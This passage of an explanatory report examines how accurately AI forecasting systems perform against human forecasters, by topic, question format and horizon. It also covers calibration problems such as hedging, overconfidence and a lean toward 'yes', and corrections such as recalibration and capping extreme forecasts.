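De Neufville, a human forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, now thinks judgment matters less than he once believed. He argues that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and that an AI system can do the analysis instead. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. These are anecdotes from someone with a commercial connection, but they suggest that AI systems may be able to use research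 to answer questions for which people need judgment.

### Results by topic

Halawi and colleagues compared their 2024 news-search system with the human crowd on the same questions, so their results show where the system was weak and not just which topics were hard:

| Topic | System | Crowd | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.004 |
| Healthcare and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
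| Politics and governance | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
| Science and technology | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Education and research | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Security and defence | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.075 |

The system nearly matched the crowd on sports, which was also the crowd's worst topic. If nobody can predict matches well, a crowd can't be much more accurate than the system.

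Halawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because each topic has fewer questions than the full set, and the differences could be noise. Their published standard errors are also probably too small. Even with those errors doubled, the system trails the crowd by more than two standard errors on both arts and economics, so the crowd was probably better on both. It is less clear that the system did unusually badly on these topics, because the arts gap exceeds the overall gap of 0.030 by only about 1.6 doubled standard errors, and the economics gap exceeds it by less than one.

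Lu tested twelve newer models on 464 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The models were given news summaries, and Lu took the mean or median of five forecasts. On the main set of 334 questions, OpenAI's o3 did best with a score of 0.135 (lower is better). GPT-4o-mini did worst with 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%.

Lu's comparisons with people are less reliable than these scores. o3 appeared to beat the human crowd's score of 0.149, but that crowd answered a different set of questions, from Halawi and colleagues. The experts' score of 0.0225 is a median across questions, while o3's much higher (worse) score is a mean. The 0.0225 equals 0.15 squared, the score for giving 15% to an event that doesn't happen, so it appears to be the experts' score on their middle question. Their mean was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, worse than o3's mean on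 the full set. Because the question sets differ, this doesn't show that o3 was better, but Lu's figures don't establish the large expert lead the paper reports either.

Eleven of the twelve models did better on politics (112 questions) than on economics and finance (82 questions). o3 scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics and finance. Lu suggests that models have trouble with numbers, or that economic outcomes may be random in the short term. One question, on whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on 30 September, supports the second explanation. The shares had closed at $230.29 on 13 September, so a sensible forecaster would say roughly 50% and score about 0.25 whatever happened. The experts also had a better median score on politics, so the economics questions may have been harder for everyone.

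Scores on topics with few questions varied considerably between question sets. GPT-4.1 scored 0.082 on 31 healthcare questions in Lu's main set but 0.179 on 13 in a second set. On sports, o3 scored 0.165 on 32 questions in the main set and 0.286 on six in the second.

Two models from the same company can have opposite strengths. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested models without search and found that geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best topic and the newer Opus 4.6's worst. They scored 0.102 and 0.229 respectively on the same 34 markets, where lower is better. All four Claude models did better on weather (up to 115 markets) than on sports (up to 243). There are no human scores on those markets for comparison, so the difference could reflect how predictable the events were.

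Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year.

Some experts think this may be one large error that affected many related questions, and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate works badly when a technology is changing this fast. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that asking a model to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies for each.

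### Multiple-choice and numeric questions

ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus also has multiple-choice and numeric ones. Its examples from spring 2026 include a multiple-choice question with four options for where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. For a numeric question on the average US price of regular gasoline in April, forecasters had to spread their probability over the possible prices. The answer was $4.103 a gallon.

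These are the bot team's head-to-head scores against the Pro forecasters, where a negative score means the bots did worse:

| Format | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.47 (21 questions) |

In its analysis of the 2025 results, Metaculus also reported that the bots had done badly on multiple-choice questions in the previous quarter. Two poor results in a row make bad luck a less likely explanation, but 17 questions are too few to measure the weakness precisely. If multiple-choice scores varied as much as scores on all questions did that season, the standard error would be about 10 points.

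The 2025 numeric score may overstate the bots' accuracy. Metaculus's software rejected forecasts that put almost no probability within a question's allowed range, so the bots' worst answers did not lower their score. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots had not mentioned the range.

By spring 2026, the bots had improved on all three formats. Their 3.47-point lead on numeric questions could be due to chance, since a similar calculation gives a standard error of about 4 points, but their improvement from −23.2 is less likely to be. Metaculus advises against giving these breakdowns much weight.

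Better code for expressing numeric forecasts may have contributed. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, builds a full probability distribution from percentiles and can add spikes at particularly likely values. Another successful bot, nostreambot, smooths the curve between its estimates. Metaculus has not tested how much either technique helps.

### Combined and conditional questions

A combined question asks about two events together. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession next year and a 30% chance that share prices fall. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. But a recession makes a fall in share prices more likely. If the chance of a fall in a recession is 70%, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

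| | Shares fall | Shares don't fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| No recession | 16% | 64% | 80% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

In ForecastBench's 2024 round, models had to give all four probabilities. With these questions included, the gap between superforecasters (0.076) and the best model, GPT-4o (0.130), was about twice the gap on single events. The human answers were calculated by multiplying single-event forecasts, as in the 6% figure above, so they did not reflect anything the humans understood about how the events were linked.

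Brier scores, where lower is better, should improve when a benchmark adds questions about combinations of two events. Exactly one of the four possible combinations happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing can give each a 25% chance and score 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on single-event questions. With these questions added, the superforecasters' score improved from 0.096 to 0.076, but the best score by any model worsened from 0.122 to 0.130. Models could also have multiplied their single-event forecasts, so they seem to have had trouble combining probabilities as well as predicting the events.

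Later ForecastBench results probably don't show whether models have overcome this, because the rounds that Bastani and colleagues described in October 2025 had 250 market questions, 250 dataset questions and apparently no combined ones.

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. In the example, the chance that shares fall is 0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 70% if there is a recession and 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 20% if there is not. Decision-makers often need forecasts in this form, for example to compare crime rates with and without a cut in police funding. Conditional forecasts are slow to test because each can be scored only if its condition comes true. The forecast that assumes a recession would go unscored four times out of five.

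FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence about their accuracy. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The models didn't seem to fully understand the concept of a conditional question.

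The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems made better or worse conditional forecasts than an average smart person, but they thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expected a new benchmark to provide better measurements within a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the effect of a decision. Alexander's example is a forecast that the US economy will probably be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, in which case the forecast would be right even if their victory did no harm.

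One possible solution is to forecast many more combinations, so that researchers can compare forecasts while holding other conditions fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position after changing one thing and observe the effect directly, though success in a game might not carry over to real events.

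### Long horizons

Most of the evidence covers forecasts over weeks or months. Questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset resolved after 42 days on average, and Lu's resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months.

ForecastBench's dataset questions reach up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons. Parity on that sample may not hold for forecasts over several years, because a base rate from recent data has more time to go out of date.

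Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. Mantic sells AI forecasts, so commercial interest doesn't explain his view. No one has been able to test it rigorously, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

Agreement between forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate. For a question about 2040, Alexander got answers of 7% and 8.8% from two AI systems, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The three may agree because they are all accurate or because they all started from the same mistaken base rate.

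A backtest could give faster results if researchers had a capable model that knew nothing about recent decades. Li and colleagues found that telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, so researchers would probably have to train one only on old texts. Otherwise, they have to wait until July 2027 to score the three-year forecasts from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, and until 2034 to score the ten-year forecasts.

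## Hedging toward fifty percent and leaning toward yes

A forecaster with good information can still lose accuracy when turning it into a probability. Researchers have suspected language models of two such errors. Hedging means giving probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence warrants, and acquiescence means giving "yes" too high a probability whatever the question asks. If a model makes either error consistently, a simple formula can remove much of it.

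If a forecaster gives 70% to events that happen 80% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.170. A forecast of 80% would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160. Hedging therefore worsens the expected score by 0.010, the square of the ten-point error.

Under Metaculus's logarithmic scores, hedging loses the most points on events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. A forecaster who says 10% for events with a 2% chance has a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than someone who says 2%, but loses about 5.1 points per question in a head-to-head comparison with them. Saying 70% when 80% is right loses about 2.6 points.

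### Telling hedging from a lack of information

Schoenegger and Park looked for hedging after GPT-4 lost to the Metaculus crowd in 2023. They suspected it came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-4's forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points away from 50%, and the crowd's were about 29 points away. But the difference in spread was not significant (p = 0.47), so they concluded that their data did not support the idea. With only 23 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

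Even a clear difference in spread would not have proved that GPT-4 hedged, because a forecaster with less information should stay closer to 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams should give each a 50% chance of winning, and should move away from 50% after learning that one team's best players are injured. Calibration is a better test because events that a hedging forecaster rates at 70% happen more than 70% of the time, and events it rates at 30% happen less than 30% of the time.

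By that test, the best bot of late 2024 did not obviously hedge, although it was more cautious than the Pros. Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts into fifths. The bot's lowest fifth averaged 7% and its highest 76%, compared with 2% and 87% for the Pros. Both sides appeared well calibrated. The bot was also worse at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't, so its caution seems to have matched how little it knew. But each fifth held only 20 to 25 questions, too few to detect modest hedging.

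Halawi and colleagues have better evidence of hedging. On their validation questions, events their news-search system rated very unlikely happened less often than it forecast, and events it rated very likely happened more often. The system rarely gave low probabilities. Its forecasts also improved more slowly than the crowd's as questions approached resolution, which is what hedging would produce as the evidence became decisive.

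They also report that, on questions where the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. If the comparison is with the crowd, the accuracy figure is puzzling, because a well-calibrated crowd would be wrong on at most 5% of such questions and the system couldn't beat it by seven points. Either the crowd was overconfident on these questions or the figure compares something else. The evidence from calibration doesn't depend on the accuracy figure.

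Halawi and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to hedge, but they did not test this. Averaging the system's six forecasts could also have contributed, because large errors on very unlikely events can only be overestimates. If three forecasts for such an event are 1%, 2% and 15%, their mean is 6%. The system's trimmed mean reduces this effect but may not remove it.

Averaging can also produce hedged forecasts when the forecasters know different things. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each have an independent piece of evidence that raises it to 70%. Together the two pieces justify about 84%, but the average of the forecasts is 70%.

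The system's hedging can't have been severe overall. Halawi and colleagues tried two standard ways of correcting its calibration, and neither improved its scores. If the system had regularly assigned a 70% probability to events that happened 80% of the time, a correction should have helped.

### Overconfidence on Kalshi questions

Nel (2025) reports the opposite problem, overconfidence, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from the Kalshi exchange. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the stated end of every model's training data, and the models received no news. All five were overconfident, and four had worse Brier scores than always forecasting the base rate of 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433, far worse than always forecasting 50%.

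Most of these Brier scores are probably wrong. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". But the prompt also said that a model with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like a request for confidence in its own answer. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was evidently reporting its confidence in "no".

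This mix-up can make a score much worse. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence and the event doesn't happen, its Brier score should be 0.0025, but it becomes 0.9025 if the 95% is read as the probability of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B show the same mismatch on many questions. Claude Opus 4.5 seems largely unaffected, since it answered "no" 191 times and gave a probability below 50% 177 times.

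The finding of overconfidence survives, because Nel also reports figures that appear to measure each model's confidence in whichever answer it favoured:

| Model | Average confidence | Answers correct | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
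| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.5 points for Claude and by 16 points for Qwen. Claude's errors were larger at the extremes. Events it rated at about 95% happened 70% of the time (20 forecasts), and events it rated at about 5% happened 19% of the time (36 forecasts). These samples are small, but in both the forecasts were too far from 50%, the opposite of hedging.

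Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which ran with very high reasoning effort, had the largest calibration error. The study did not include GPT-5.2 at a lower setting, so the larger error could come from other differences between the models. The mix-up also distorts GPT-5.2's calibration error more than any other model's.

### Why the findings conflict

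Nel's models had to forecast without news, which can leave a model confidently wrong, as Douven's models were on the newest questions. Halawi and colleagues' system, by contrast, had news, averaged several forecasts and used a fine-tuned model. They found that their base models were less well calibrated without these additions.

The way researchers select forecasts can also produce both results from a single model. Halawi and colleagues looked at questions on which the crowd was nearly certain, while Nel looked at those on which the model was. For example, a crowd might know the true chances of 200 events, which are 2% for 100 of them and 50% for the rest. If a model forecasts 2% for half of the 2% events and 30% for the other half, its average forecast for them is 16%, so it seems to hedge.

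The same model wrongly forecasts 2% for 20 of the 50% events and correctly forecasts 50% for the rest. With the 50 events from the other half, 70 events now have a 2% forecast. About 11 of them, or 16%, will happen, so the model also seems overconfident. Both descriptions are accurate, and both arise because the model doesn't reliably distinguish nearly impossible events from the others.

The prompts may matter too. Nel's models had to answer "yes" or "no" before giving a probability, while Halawi and colleagues asked theirs to check for overconfidence and underconfidence before giving a final number. Nel used only one prompt, so the size of any effect is unknown.

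Schoenegger and Park thought training on human feedback might make models too cautious. Nel suggests that people give higher ratings to answers that sound confident, which would make models overconfident. Either effect is plausible, but neither study compared a model before and after this training.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes the forecasts of four Claude models, also without search, as "hedged". Part of its evidence is that the average correlation between different models' errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on recent questions. This shows that the models agreed, but not that they were too cautious. Staying close to the base rate is also reasonable for a model without recent news.

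### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors are consistent, researchers can correct them with a formula fitted on past questions. The most common method is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling. It works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Researchers choose the values of a and b that best fit past outcomes. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, which corrects hedging. If a is between 0 and 1, they move toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A negative b lowers every forecast, which corrects a lean toward yes.

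A forecast of 70% has odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33 and log-odds of 0.847. With a = 1.64 and b = 0, the new log-odds are 1.39, so the new odds are about 4 to 1, or 80%. The same formula turns 30% into 20% and 95% into 99.2%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

The correction makes some forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 70% to 80% improves the Brier score by 0.05 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. The correction would make overconfident models like Nel's less accurate.

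When Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both highly significant. Metaculus calls the gains small, but 0.016 is more than half the 0.030 by which Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the crowd, if such different questions can be compared. A similar adjustment took the 539 system from just behind the Metaculus crowd to just ahead of it.

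A gain from recalibration shows that forecasts were miscalibrated, but not how. The same formula can correct hedging, overconfidence or a lean toward yes, so the values of a and b matter as much as the improvement in the score.

These values may also go out of date. One bot maker told Wilson and Bash that the latest models seemed a bit better than older ones and that manual calibration could make their forecasts worse. This was an impression rather than a test. But if a new model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, a formula that raises them to 80% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.010, exactly as much as the hedging it was meant to correct.

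### Capping extreme forecasts

Many bot makers also set a highest and lowest probability that their bots can submit. In Metaculus's survey of its autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of prize winners did this. Among the winners, setting these limits correlated with a bot's score (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). Of the top 15, 47% set limits, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

This is deliberate hedging, and it can improve the average score because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A cap that lowers forecasts of 99.9% to 99% improves the average if those forecasts are wrong more than about once in 255 times.

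Bots make mistakes that could easily push the error rate above that. Bot makers told Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts. The bot nostreambot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units. A cap limits the damage from such mistakes, which better calibration on ordinary questions wouldn't prevent.

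The survey doesn't prove that capping caused the higher scores, since developers who thought to add a cap may have been more careful in other ways. A bot can combine capping with recalibration. It could use the formula above to raise a 70% forecast to 80%, with a 97% cap to stop the formula from raising 95% to 99.2%.

### The lean toward yes in twelve models

Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that their twelve models had a bias similar to acquiescence, the tendency of people answering questionnaires to agree with statements regardless of their content. The models' 1,007 forecasts had a mean of 57.35% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes.

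They report that the average was significantly above 50%, with a t-statistic of 86.20. This statistic is the average's distance from 50%, here 7.35 points, divided by the standard error. The standard deviation of the forecasts was 20.93 points, so the standard error is 20.93 ÷ √1007 = 0.66 points, and the statistic should be 7.35 ÷ 0.66, or about 11. Testing against 0.5 instead of 50 gives almost exactly the published figure, which suggests that someone entered 50% as 0.5.

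Even 11 is too high, because the calculation treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent, although they came from asking twelve models the same 31 questions up to three times each. If all the forecasts on a question had been identical, there would have been only 31 independent observations and the statistic would have been about 2. The true value lies between 2 and 11, so the models' average was probably above 50% for questions of this kind.

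An average forecast above 50% is a mistake only if fewer events happen than the forecasts imply. In the twelve-model study, forecasts averaging 57% implied about 18 Yes answers out of 31, four more than there were. But chance alone would typically move the number of Yes answers by nearly three, even if the questions were unrelated to one another. The study is therefore consistent with a lean toward yes, but it doesn't establish one.

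Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, which covers the third quarter of 2024, has evidence from more questions. When the leading bots forecast a 29% chance, the event happened only 12% of the time. Hedging alone could explain this, because hedging and acquiescence both make low forecasts too high. Above 50%, hedging makes forecasts too low, while acquiescence still makes them too high.

The bots' forecasts were generally too high, and Metaculus called this a "positive bias". On the five questions where they lost most to the Pros, the bots forecast between 70% and 75%, the Pros forecast much lower probabilities, and every question resolved No. The bots also made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros did, and in its next report Metaculus described the same team as underconfident. The bots may have been both underconfident and biased toward yes.

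If a developer corrected for hedging when the model's bias was acquiescence, or the reverse, the low forecasts would improve but the high ones would get worse. Metaculus suggested an adjustment that would lower a forecast of 30% to 20%. A formula that corrects for hedging, with a = 1.64 and b = 0, does this but also raises 70% to 80%. A formula that corrects for acquiescence, with a = 1 and b = −0.54, also lowers 30% to 20%, but it lowers 70% to 58%.

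### Asking a question and its opposite

A model whose forecasts are too high on average may be acquiescing, or it may not know how rarely the events in forecasting questions happen. On Metaculus, about twice as many questions resolve No as resolve Yes. A model that overestimates how often governments fall or companies launch products on time will give too many high forecasts, even if it has no preference for the word "yes".

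Asking each question both ways shows whether a model's forecast is too high because it leans toward yes or because it has a poor base rate. Suppose a model gives 57% when asked whether a government will fall by June, and 43% when asked whether it will survive until then. The answers add up to 100%, so the model has no lean toward yes. If governments in this position fall only 45% of the time, the model has a poor base rate.

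Now suppose it gives 57% and 53%, which add up to 110%. If the model adds the same amount to every "yes", the lean is half the excess, or five points, and its underlying estimate is 52%. With a true rate of 45%, the other seven points of error come from a poor base rate. Hedging wouldn't affect the total, because 80% and 20% would become, for example, 70% and 30%, which still add up to 100%.

This test may mislead if a model misreads a question with a negative in it. Using natural opposites such as "fall" and "survive" reduces that risk. Schoenegger and colleagues asked the models each question only in Metaculus's wording, so they can't tell from their results whether the cause was acquiescence or a poor base rate.

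Metaculus ran a related consistency test in 2024. It asked, for example, how likely the total value of all cryptocurrencies was to be above $1.5 trillion on a certain date, above $2 trillion, and between the two. The first probability should equal the sum of the other two. Across such questions, the Pros' median forecasts gave a sum 1.02 times as large as it should have been, and the bot team's gave one 1.24 times as large. Most individual bots did considerably worse.

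Metaculus treated this inconsistency in the bots' forecasts as a failure to take account of scale, but hedging or acquiescence could also produce it, so the test can't identify the cause. Suppose the correct probabilities are 30% for above $2 trillion and 20% for $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which makes 50% for above $1.5 trillion. A forecaster who hedges by moving every forecast a quarter of the way to 50% would give 35%, 27.5% and 50%, so the first two would add up to 1.25 times the third. A forecaster who adds 16 points to every "yes" would give 46%, 36% and 66%, a ratio of 1.24.

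Bot makers can fix some of this inconsistency without knowing the cause. When organisers split a multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no questions, the bots' probabilities for the options often added up to more than 150%, according to Metaculus. Phil Godzin's bot grouped related questions and forecast them together, so that the model could give consistent answers. Godzin thought the grouping might explain much of the bot's success in late 2024, when it won by a wide margin.

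### Whether newer models still lean toward yes

Godzin's bot showed no obvious lean toward yes. Its prompt stated that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes and that the model had been overconfident in the past. Its five worst results against the Pros were all on questions where it gave a probability of 23% or less and the answer was Yes, the reverse of the previous quarter's pattern. Telling a model the base rate may be enough to correct a lean toward yes, but this evidence is weak because the bot also differed from its rivals in many other ways and the five questions were chosen for their bad results.

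Nel's data allow a rough check on a model from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts averaged about 44%, and 40% of the events happened. The standard error of that four-point difference is nearly three percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The difference is also much smaller than the 12-point difference in the twelve-model study.

Nel's five models each answered "yes" between 69 and 109 times, while about 120 of the events (40%) happened. This rules out only a strong lean toward "yes". When just 40% of events happen, a model that is unsure about everything should answer "no" to every question, so a model could lean toward "yes" and still give fewer than 120 "yes" answers.

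Tournament results are harder to interpret because the prompts may correct for a lean. In spring 2026, Metaculus still reminded its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That lowers forecasts on questions about whether something will change, but raises them on questions such as whether a record will still stand. The instruction therefore corrects an overestimate of how often things change, not a preference for "yes". Metaculus has kept the prompt much the same since 2024, so its results don't show how much the instruction helps.

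Any hedging or lean toward yes that remained in the best bots of 2026 seems to have lowered their scores only slightly overall. A bot that forecast 10% whenever the Pros correctly forecast 2% would have lost about five points per question to them, but the spring bot team trailed the Pros by only 1.25. Better information on some questions could still have made up for hedging on others.
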